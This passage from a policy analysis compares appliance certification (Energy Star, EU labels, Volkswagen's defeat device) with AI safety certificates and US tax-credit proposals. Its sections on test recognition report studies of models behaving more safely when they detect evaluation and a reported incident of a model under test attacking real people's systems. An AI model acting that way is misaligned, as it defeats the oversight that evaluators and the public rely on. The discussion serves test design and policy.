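Houde concludes that manufacturers and retailers captured most, if not all, of the value of the electricity saved, but his figures for the matched pairs suggest a smaller share. The models in a pair differed by about 80 kilowatt-hours a year, which he values at about $100 over a refrigerator's life. He treats an extra markup of about 1% as enough to capture the whole saving, but $100 is 10% of the average price of $1,000. The markup he found, including the part due to lower electricity use, was 1 to 3%, or $10 to $30. That would leave most of the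 saving with the buyer, unless manufacturers took more of it through higher wholesale prices, which this comparison leaves out.

Some buyers probably overpaid. Between 10 and 20% of shoppers, depending on income, judged efficiency by the label alone. Houde estimates they would pay an extra $164 to $430 for a certified refrigerator, well above the $100 or so it might save them.

He also simulated charging firms $10 for each certified refrigerator they sold. The fee would raise about $65 million a year, enough to cover the $57 million the entire programme cost. But firms would pass nearly all of it on to buyers, who would lose an average of $7.90 per refrigerator sold, certified or not, while firms would lose 56 cents.

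### What manufacturers would have made without the label

Estimates of the energy saved by Energy Star often assume that, without the label, every refrigerator would only just meet the legal standard. They therefore attribute to the label all the electricity that certified models save relative to that standard. Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, tested this assumption by simulating the American refrigerator market with and without the label.

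Without the label, more refrigerators just met the legal standard, but a small share far exceeded the old Energy Star requirement, and overall efficiency rose. For example, suppose that with the label, four models in ten just meet the standard and six beat it by 20%, an average of 12%. If six just met the standard without the label and four beat it by 35%, the average would be 14%. Houde found that enough buyers cared about running costs to make very efficient models worth selling. Consumers in every income group were better off without the label, while firms tended to do slightly worse.

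This result counts against the programme, but it depends on the assumptions. Houde found that the label could benefit society overall if energy was cheap or the requirement was very strict. In an earlier draft, Houde (2013) found that the programme did well on economic efficiency, mostly by raising firms' profits. Consumers were better off without the label in that version too.

The EPA estimates that Energy Star has saved Americans more than $500 billion in energy costs since 1992, according to KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). Houde's simulation suggests that the label's contribution to these savings may have been negative for at least one major product, refrigerators, but it cannot be used to correct the total because it covers no other products.

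### Grades instead of a single pass mark

The European Union's energy label is compulsory and sorts appliances into grades from A to G. Grades can give manufacturers a reason to keep improving products that already meet a single pass mark. If a label only requires a washing machine to beat the legal standard by 20%, a manufacturer whose machine beats it by 22% gets no further benefit from the label by raising that to 30%. Under a graded label, the improvement would earn a higher grade if one started at 30%.

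In *Energy labels in the European Union*, Kesselring (2025) found that washing machine sales were still strongly concentrated around the thresholds between grades. Shoppers responded to the grade and gave too little weight to differences within it. But a new segment of the market also grew up at the highest threshold, so the label did more than move existing machines just past the nearest one. A top grade beyond what most manufacturers currently offer can give them something to aim for.

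Kesselring found no evidence that firms charged extra for a better grade, and attributes this to competition. Houde found a price premium in America, but the two studies differ in product and market as well as in the type of label, so comparing them can't show that grades keep prices down.

A top grade stops distinguishing products once most of them reach it. The EU first responded by adding A+, A++ and A+++. In 2021 it began returning to a plain A to G scale, on which a former A+++ product might earn only a B or C, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026). The new scale left less room to improve for some products than for others. Soon after it took effect, no dishwasher on sale had reached A, but more than 40% of washing machine models were already in A or B.

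Revising a scale also takes time. The labels the EU revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication. The legal deadline for new labels on air conditioners and ovens was August 2023, but the Commission was still preparing them in June 2026. An AI safety certificate would need new grades much more often, because developers release several generations of models in the time one such revision takes.

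If an EU member state subsidises products that have an energy label, EU law requires it to target the two highest grades that already contain a significant number of models, or higher grades. As products improve, the standard for a subsidy rises without new legislation. A similar rule in the United States could have ruled out rebates for dishwashers that only met the Energy Star requirement, because most dishwashers already met it.

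### Checking what manufacturers report

For most of Energy Star's history, a manufacturer could also get the label by lying. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes. It then sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 got it, two were unsuccessful, and three had received no answer when the investigation ended.

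One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Nobody questioned the claim that a heat pump was more efficient than every certified product on the programme's website, and the heat pump qualified for federal tax credits and state rebates. Real companies contacted two of the fake manufacturers, wanting to buy their products.

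The programme relied mostly on companies to vouch for their own products and required independent verification for only four of the 20. In two of those cases the check worked because the programme had chosen the firm that had to do it. In another, GAO got past the check simply by certifying that its product met a safety standard for ozone.

GAO did not examine products already on sale. Officials said that tests of those products and complaints from competitors helped maintain standards. Competitors did sometimes catch errors, as with the refrigerators that lost their label in 2010. But a company has little reason to expose a test procedure that makes its own products look better too.

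After the investigation, the EPA moved to outside certification with independent testing. Manufacturers objected to the burden. Houde describes the result as a hybrid in which some products go through outside certification, while companies can still submit a list of others.

Except for boilers, the EU relies mainly on manufacturers' own declarations, and retests give some idea of how unreliable these can be. The European Commission reports that in one joint project, national authorities sent 265 products to laboratories, and 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. The authorities had picked products they thought likely to fail, so the rate for the whole market is probably lower. Member states recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections between 2017 and 2025, fewer than one for every 500 of the around two million models in the EU's database.

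The Trump administration tried to end Energy Star in 2025. More than 1,000 manufacturers, builders and other organisations asked the administration to keep it, and in early 2026 Congress gave it $33 million. By then, KIOS reports, staff losses had slowed the certification of new products. Weeks later, the Department of Energy became the lead agency under a ten-year agreement, according to Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. The department and the Environmental Protection Agency finalised their transition plan by September, according to Freedman (2026), *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*.

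### Products that do well only in the test

Anyone who repeats a test can catch a manufacturer that lied about the result. But a manufacturer that knows the test procedure can avoid being caught by designing a product that passes only under test conditions.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on. Laboratories ran these tests on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EPA made the deception public in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. An AI model that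 can detect a safety test could behave similarly without anyone having programmed it to.

Manufacturers can also game a test without secret software. A carmaker might enter the lightest version of a model or fit tyres that roll unusually easily. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied the official carbon ratings of European cars, which come from laboratory measurements of fuel use, and found that gaming had increased sharply. According to a summary under the same title on the website of the Cato Institute, a think tank, the average gap between test and road performance exceeded 50% for 2014 models. With a 50% gap, a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would use 7.5 on the road.

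According to the summary, about 65% of the gains in fuel economy measured in laboratories since the EU's policy began were false. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage, the missing emission cuts across Europe were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

Gaming the tests misleads drivers about fuel costs, but it also saves carmakers the expense of improving the car, and some of that saving may reach buyers through lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained overall under a wide range of assumptions, even when they believed the misleading ratings, because the lower prices outweighed the harm.

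Suppose a real improvement would cost €1,000 per car and save the driver €700 in fuel. If a carmaker games the test instead and cuts its price by the full €1,000, the buyer gains €300. If it cuts the price by only €500, the buyer loses €200. Buyers therefore do worse when carmakers face little competition and can keep the money they saved, or when the fuel savings would have been worth more than the price cut. In either case, the extra emissions affect everyone else.

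An AI company's customers might also benefit when the company games a safety test, if the product is cheaper or more capable as a result and other people bear the risk. The customers would then have little reason to complain, so their satisfaction would be poor evidence that the certificate worked.

### Making a test harder to game

An inspector who buys a product anonymously from a shop can avoid testing a sample that the manufacturer has prepared for the purpose. For an AI model, this would mean testing through an ordinary customer account. But an ordinary account gives a tester less access than the US government gets under its voluntary testing agreements. A government would need both kinds of test to find out what a model can do and what customers get. It would also have to repeat the tests through customer accounts, because a developer can change a model that runs on its own computers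 at any time. Anonymous buying would not have exposed Volkswagen, because every car it sold with the software could detect the laboratory test.

Varying the test makes it harder to prepare for, but it also makes the results less consistent. The EU began requiring on-road pollution tests for new types of car in September 2017. Weather, traffic and measurement error affect the result on the road, so regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Changing the questions in each AI safety test would cause a similar problem. A developer could miss out on a tax credit because it got harder questions than its competitor, and the government would struggle to tell whether models were becoming safer from one year to the next.

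Retesting a typical product model in a laboratory also costs €1,000 to €10,000, according to the European Commission. Authorities catch more offenders for the same money if they concentrate on suspicious products, but then they can't estimate how common cheating is. Testing some randomly chosen products as well would let them estimate this, and no manufacturer could count on escaping a check.

Penalties have to be larger when checks are rare. If cheating on one model is worth €100,000 to a manufacturer and the authorities check one model in 500, the fine has to exceed €50 million to make cheating unprofitable. If they check one in ten, a fine of just over €1 million is enough. Taking away the label is a weak deterrent by itself, because the manufacturer loses only a label its product never qualified for and keeps whatever it earned before getting caught.

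Very large fines can also punish honest mistakes. Houde attributes the understated figures behind the 2010 case to a problematic testing procedure. A company that fears a ruinous fine for such an error may stay out of a voluntary scheme. Governments also have to be willing to collect the fines. Mondaq found little public evidence that the Department of Energy had enforced its compulsory appliance standards in the 14 months before March 2026, when it sued the manufacturer Friedrich over an unpaid penalty.

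AI developers would be easier to police than appliance manufacturers in one respect, because so few companies build the most advanced models that a government could retest every certified one after release. No European authority could do that with two million appliances. Because it would be likely to catch cheats, the government could keep fines low enough that honest developers would still take part.

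## How reliable AI safety tests are as a condition for payment

A government that pays for test results needs a test that is reliable, meaning it gives the same model about the same score every time, and valid, meaning the score reflects how safe the model is. Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results were reliable but not valid, because its diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the test.

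If a test is unreliable, the government pays some developers whose models passed by luck and turns away others whose models are good enough. If it is invalid, the government consistently pays for something other than safety, and developers have a reason to produce more of it.

A repeatable score on an AI safety test can still be a poor measure of a model's ability to recognize unsafe behavior. The R-Judge benchmark gives a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks which ones were unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure. It would get the same score on every run without examining any of the records. Five of the 21 models tested in the paper scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

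The measure, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The program flags every record, so it catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690. Averaging its accuracy on safe records and on unsafe records would give 0.5, the same as guessing.

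### Passing by chance

Suppose a certificate requires a model to answer at least 95% of 500 questions safely, and a developer submits a model that answers 94% of such questions safely. On average it will give 30 unsafe answers, and the limit is 25. But the number varies by about five from one set of questions to another, so the model will sometimes pass. The probability is

P(pass) = Σ C(500, k) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 25,

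which is about 20%. If the developer can make ten independent attempts and submit the best one, the probability rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a pass were worth $2 million and each attempt cost $50,000, a single attempt would bring in $400,000 on average, so the developer would have every reason to keep trying.

A longer test makes luck less important, and it also helps developers whose models deserve to pass.

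| Questions | 94% model passes on one attempt | Passes on the best of three | Passes on the best of ten | 96% model fails one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 49% | 89% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 9% | 27% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Banning retries on the 500-question test would cut the 94% model's chance of passing from 89% to 20%, but one in nine developers with a 96% model would fail with no way to appeal. A better rule would allow retries and count every attempt. If the assessor pooled ten attempts, each with fresh questions, they would be equivalent to a 5,000-question test, which the 94% model would almost never pass.

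These figures assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. If the 500 questions were 100 situations, each worded in five ways, and the model treated all five wordings alike, the test would be only as informative as one with 100 questions. The 94% model would then pass 44% of the time on a single attempt.

Keeping the questions secret matters at least as much as the number of questions. If the developer had seen 100 of the 500 questions and trained the model to answer them all safely, its chance of passing on one attempt would rise from 20% to about 63%. If it had done this with 250, the chance would be over 99%, even though the model was no safer on any other question. The assessor can prevent this by hiding the questions, but also has to replace them between attempts. Otherwise the developer can learn from its scores which changes to the model happen to suit that set.

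Safety test results can vary between runs because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that some models refuse a harmful request on one run and comply on another. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examined a scoring tool meant partly for organisations choosing which model to buy. For models with working safeguards, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though this somewhat understates the variation because the nine runs were drawn from the same ten.

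The grader's verdicts can also vary. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, one AI model judges other models' answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when the judge assessed the same answers again, 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed, although the total score moved by only about a point. A scheme that pays according to the total could tolerate this, but one that disqualifies a model for a single harmful answer would need people to check that answer.

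Few benchmarks report how large such errors are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Longer tests and more reruns make a score more reliable, but they can't make it measure the right thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. They took 26 chat models and combined their results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of +1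 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a good score is supposed to show | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises what people consider wrong | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| It gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| It treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | +0.33 |
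| It resists prompts that people wrote to get past refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| It doesn't just agree with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with general ability as those tests were with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to ability or to the computing power used in training. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

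A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods, which is what TruthfulQA measures. But developers already spend billions of dollars making models more capable, so a reward for a higher TruthfulQA score would mostly pay them for improvements they would have made anyway.

WMDP scores have a strong negative correlation with capability, so a developer can't improve its score by building a more capable model, but a weak model scores well simply because it knows little. A government that paid for good scores would reward some developers just for having weak models. It could instead compare the same model before and after the developer's safety work. Ren and colleagues found that researchers' informal norms for controlling for capability tended to erode over time, but a payment contract could make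 this comparison compulsory.

The models in this study are now old, and the results for any one benchmark may have changed.

### Tests with the same name and different results

More recent work has found that benchmarks for the same safety property often rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank models in a similar order. Ability benchmarks in the same group usually did this, but safety benchmarks often did not, and some pairs with the same label produced nearly unrelated rankings.

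A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between two benchmarks as a shared subject. A developer that trained a model to score well with AI judges might therefore raise its results on several supposedly separate safety tests at once.

Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, turned out to track reasoning more closely than bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and either error lowers the accuracy score by the same amount. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

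Tests can legitimately disagree, since "bias" or "safety" can cover several different things, but this means the choice of benchmark can decide who gets paid. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three agent-safety benchmarks, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge it was the worst at recognising safe behaviour, calling 96% of the safe records unsafe. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because the score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries and fails can get the same score as one that refuses.

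Small samples can also mislead whoever designs the scheme. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a strong trade-off between performance on R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they looked at 18 models. A government that studied only the few frontier companies could easily base its payment rules on such a pattern.

### Models that recognise a test

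Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it may change how the model behaves. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models, using up to five wordings, whether each transcript came from a test. They chose the wordings separately for each model because questions that worked well with one could work badly with another.

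The score is the probability that a model will rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. Freely downloadable models may be worse at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them and found that 24 did better than chance, with a top score of 0.714.

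These experiments ask the model outright whether it is being tested, but a model working on a task may never consider this. The evidence is mixed on whether models that do recognise a test change their behaviour. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and the models' bias fell sharply. In the robot-control tests in *SayDo* (2026), one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in one episode it reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

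Even if a model behaves only modestly more safely when it recognises a test, its certificate could be misleading. Suppose a model behaves unsafely 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 12% of the time otherwise, and the certificate allows up to 5%. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, its measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, and it passes. If further training lets it recognise 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 2.5%, although its rate in real use is still 12%.

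Some improvements in safety test results may already be due partly to models recognising that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, which may account for part of the improvement. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to attack real people's systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations of similar situations, the developer's newer models broke the rules much less often. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested on whether they follow their developers' intentions (their alignment), so the institute could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

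A certificate based on observed behaviour therefore shows only that the model behaved well under conditions it may have recognised as a test. A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. Models sometimes misbehave because they think their surroundings aren't real, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such failures seriously. In the July incident, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. A government could reasonably withhold payment after a failure without treating a pass as proof of safety.

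Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness beside every safety result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentions a test during evaluations and during real use. This comparison can expose an unrealistic test, but a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. An assessor also can't correct a safety score by subtracting an awareness score, because Nayan and colleagues found that a model's skill at spotting tests poorly predicted how much its behaviour changed.

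More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which OpenAI researchers took real conversations with earlier models, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. The paper reports that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these conversations as in real use. The method also forecasts how often a model will misbehave after release, which anyone with access to the later conversations can check. When the frequency of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

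The forecasts still had large errors. For one kind of misbehaviour, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from a new model, and the actual figure was 35.2. Across all categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

### Improving a metric without reducing harm

A grader may also give different scores to equally harmful material, and a company can exploit this without the model's involvement. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analysed this problem mathematically for platforms that recommend content. In their analysis, a regulator publishes a method for scoring harmful content and sets a limit on the average score. The platform then chooses which content to show and in which version, such as the same video with a different caption or the same hateful message in different words.

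The paper's first result is that a platform can game any metric that scores each version of an item separately if two equally harmful versions get different scores. In one example, a harmful item scores 0.95 in its original version and 0.15 in a disguised one. A platform that showed everyone only the disguised version would average 0.15 and pass an audit with a limit of 0.20, although everything it showed was harmful.

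The remedy is to group equivalent versions together and give each one the highest score in its group, so the disguised version would also score 0.95. Burnat and Davidson prove that this is the smallest correction that treats equivalent versions alike and never lowers a score. It also puts a ceiling on the real harm:

harmful share ≤ (average corrected score) / α + η.

The auditor finds the top score in each harmful group and sets α to the lowest of these. The term η allows for errors in grouping and labelling. If α is 0.85, η is zero and the limit is 0.20, at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5% of what the platform shows can be harmful.

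In a test of the correction on 500 invented catalogues of content, a platform maximised its own benefit within the limit. Under the ordinary metric, everything it showed was harmful. Under the corrected metric, an average of 11.6% was harmful. Using the average score in each group instead of the highest would have allowed 26.6%.

The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The versions in a group must be equally harmful, and the scoring system must give a high score to at least one version in every harmful group. If the top score in some harmful group is only 0.05, the formula gives a ceiling of 400%, which is useless. The error allowance must also hold for every item, because a platform can show mostly the items that the auditor got wrong.

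An AI safety test could use the same idea. If a model gives the same dangerous instructions as plain text, as a story or in another language, the assessor could score all three by the version that its grader rates as most dangerous. This would make false alarms more common. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the assessor checks 20 independent versions of a harmless answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. The guarantee also doesn't cover lobbying over the rules or disguises that the auditor hasn't listed. It limits harm only in the material that the auditor measures, so it doesn't protect against a model that behaves differently outside the test.

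### What current tests capture well and poorly

Current tests work best for refusals. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for whether models refuse harmful requests and benchmarks for whether they refuse harmless ones measured clearly different things, and that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A scheme that rewarded good results on both would stop a developer from qualifying with a model that refuses nearly everything. Tests of resistance to misuse also agree with one another to some extent. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to a separate set of prompts designed to get past refusals, but the sample was only 19 models, so the true figure could be much lower.

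Tests can also measure common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, because a developer can collect thousands of examples and check its forecasts after release. They are much worse at measuring how serious a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks score only how often a model passes or fails, ignoring severity. On such a test, a model that insults one user in 100 would score worse than a model that helps one in 1,000 build a weapon.

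Tests of agents have further gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour, of which 34 run in closed test environments. Twenty-four of the 40 measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that does nothing can do well on them.

Ren and colleagues could not include some kinds of safety work in 2024, such as making models' reasoning transparent and finding backdoors hidden in a model, because no established benchmarks existed for them. Research on how interactions between AI systems endanger people is also hard to assess with tests that examine one model at a time. A reward based on today's tests would favour all of this work less than training models to refuse requests.

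### When an imperfect measure is still worth rewarding

No test of a complex product is perfect, and delaying payment until a perfect test exists would leave developers with too little reason to test. An imperfect test can justify payment if enough of the improvement it measures is real and the payment doesn't displace too much other safety work.

The multitask model can be used to estimate roughly how reliable a test must be to justify a subsidy. In the earlier example, the best subsidy was 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, the harm that a unit of measured work prevented minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaced. If only a share q of the measured work makes the model safer, and the rest only raises the score, the best subsidy becomes 3q − 1.5. It falls to 0.9 if 80% of the measured work makes the model safer, and to zero if only half does. If measured work displaced nothing, the best subsidy would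 be 3q, and even a fairly poor test would justify some payment.

The share of test score gains that reflects real safety improvement also depends on how much it costs to game the test. Suppose a developer can earn a $1 million reward by fixing a safety problem for $3 million, and the fix would bring in another $2.5 million from customers, leaving the developer $500,000 ahead. If it could earn the same reward by spending $200,000 to train the model on questions similar to those in the test, it would come out $800,000 ahead and leave the problem unfixed. If better-hidden questions raised the cost of gaming to $700,000, gaming would still be possible but would earn only $300,000, less than the fix.

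A false pass can do more harm than having no certificate if it persuades a customer, such as a hospital, to let a model act without supervision. A government could avoid some of this danger by paying developers to run a test and publish the result, whatever the score. Developers would then have less to gain from gaming the test, although they would still want a good result for their reputation. The government would have to specify the test and check that developers had run it properly, because otherwise they would have an incentive to run an easy one.

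## The proposed US tax credits for AI safety research and certified AI products

Two US tax credit proposals would reward safety research as well as testing, so they could pay for some of the safety work that current tests don't measure. But the tax authority would have to decide which research counts as safety research. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026.

### What the credits would pay for

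In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) write that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They think the US government is unwilling to regulate American developers for fear of losing ground to China. They argue that tax incentives could make safety research profitable without making research into more capable models unprofitable. They propose a tax credit for developers' safety research, tax incentives for people and companies that buy secure AI products, and the recovery of tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety projects.

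Their 2025 draft was harsher and included escalating tax penalties for developers that broke the rules (TaxProf Blog, *Eyal & Arbel*, 2025). The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, lists surcharges for preventable risks and the recapture of tax benefits if a subsidised company's system later failed badly. The research credit would have covered alignment research, interpretability, tests against deliberate attacks, and staff training in secure design.

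In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) gives the example of a buyer's credit that takes 10% off the price of each token, the fragment of text by which developers usually charge. To qualify, a model would need a certificate covering its resistance to attack, safeguards against misuse, how well people can interpret its reasoning, and its resistance to "deceptive alignment", which means behaving well in training while pursuing other aims. The certifier would update the criteria once or twice a year. Foreign developers would also have a reason to qualify, because their American customers would get the credit. Arbel cites appliance incentives as a precedent.

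The credit would also make AI cheaper, so people would use more of it. If certified models caused 5% less harm per use but customers used them 10% more, total harm would rise by about 4.5%. A business that already spends $1 million a year on a qualifying model would collect $100,000 without changing anything.

The two credits would need different judges. For the research credit, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the earlier draft, relies on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which already assesses claims for ordinary research credits. Developers would have to file detailed safety documents, and the IRS would draw on emerging industry benchmarks. For the buyer's credit, Narotzki mentions standards from bodies such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. He also notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and might need retraining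 or outside help. The draft would address this by starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later. That makes the credit easier to administer, but it also makes it easier for developers to claim the credit for ordinary work.

The rival proposal, *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), came from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would offer a 25% credit for research in eight areas, including alignment, data privacy, bias, and how people and AI work together. Developers would have to publish their findings, with sensitive parts removed, and maintain a public plan for managing risk. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme. They could consult NIST and the Federal Trade Commission about definitions but would not have to. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax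 incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group wanted the credit in that year's large budget bill, but the bill became law without it.

### A rule meant to prevent free riding

Under the group's proposal, a developer's safety spending qualifies only if it exceeds the previous year's. Haykel explains in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that this rule is meant to reward new spending instead of subsidising what developers already do. Whether it would do so depends on a detail the proposal leaves unclear.

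Haykel gives the example of a hypothetical developer with $1 billion in income and $40 million in qualifying investments. He applies the 25% rate to the full $40 million, which gives a credit of $10 million. If the company had spent $39 million the year before, it would get $10 million even though it had increased its spending by only $1 million. If the credit covered only the increase, the company would get $250,000.

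Both versions reward companies for varying their spending from year to year. A company that spends $40 million every year gets nothing. One that alternates between $30 million and $50 million spends the same on average but gets a credit every second year, worth $12.5 million if the credit covers all its spending or $5 million if it covers only the increase. A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the three years before the law, would remove this incentive, though it would go out of date as companies grew.

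Haykel also describes the $10 million as tax-exempt income. A $10 million credit would cut the company's tax bill by the full $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax would cut it by $2.1 million, making the subsidy about 5% of safety spending instead of 25%. Neither form helps a developer that makes a loss and owes no tax, so Haykel suggests letting such companies receive the credit as cash or sell it.

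### Whether rich companies would respond

The largest AI developers can already afford more safety research. Arbel argues that a tax credit only has to change how they spend the next dollar, when a research director is deciding how to use the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

Suppose the director can spend $10 million on either a capability project that would bring in $12 million or a safety project that would bring in $10 million. A 25% credit raises the return on the safety project to $12.5 million, which makes it the more profitable choice regardless of the company's total wealth. But if the capability project would bring in $30 million, it remains more profitable despite the credit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's own figures on how companies divide their spending suggest that the gap in returns is often large.

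Arbel's main example is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, he writes, later left it with 1 to 2%. The example shows how much room there is for improvement, but also that the scarce resource was computing power, which a tax credit doesn't directly supply. If an hour on a chip costs $3 and could earn $10 from customers, a company that uses it for a safety experiment gives up the $10 and gets a credit of 75 cents.

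Rich developers do care about tax credits, however. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to change a rule on the ordinary research credit, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) describes. A company can claim the credit for renting computers, but not if it is a computer's "primary user". The rule is meant to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. AI developers often reserve whole blocks of a cloud provider's capacity, and it is unclear whether that makes them the primary user. A credit for safety research could lead to similar disputes over which experiments count as safety research.

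The ordinary tax breaks for research also limit what a new credit can do. *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that American corporations deducted more than $327 billion of research costs in 2021, which saved them $69 billion in tax. These breaks lower the cost of both safety and capability research, so only the extra credit for safety would shift effort from capability to safety.

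### Rare diseases, quality awards and workplace safety

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of these drugs, compared with only a handful in the decade before the Act. The companies were already rich, so the case supports his point that a subsidy can redirect effort even when companies aren't short of money.

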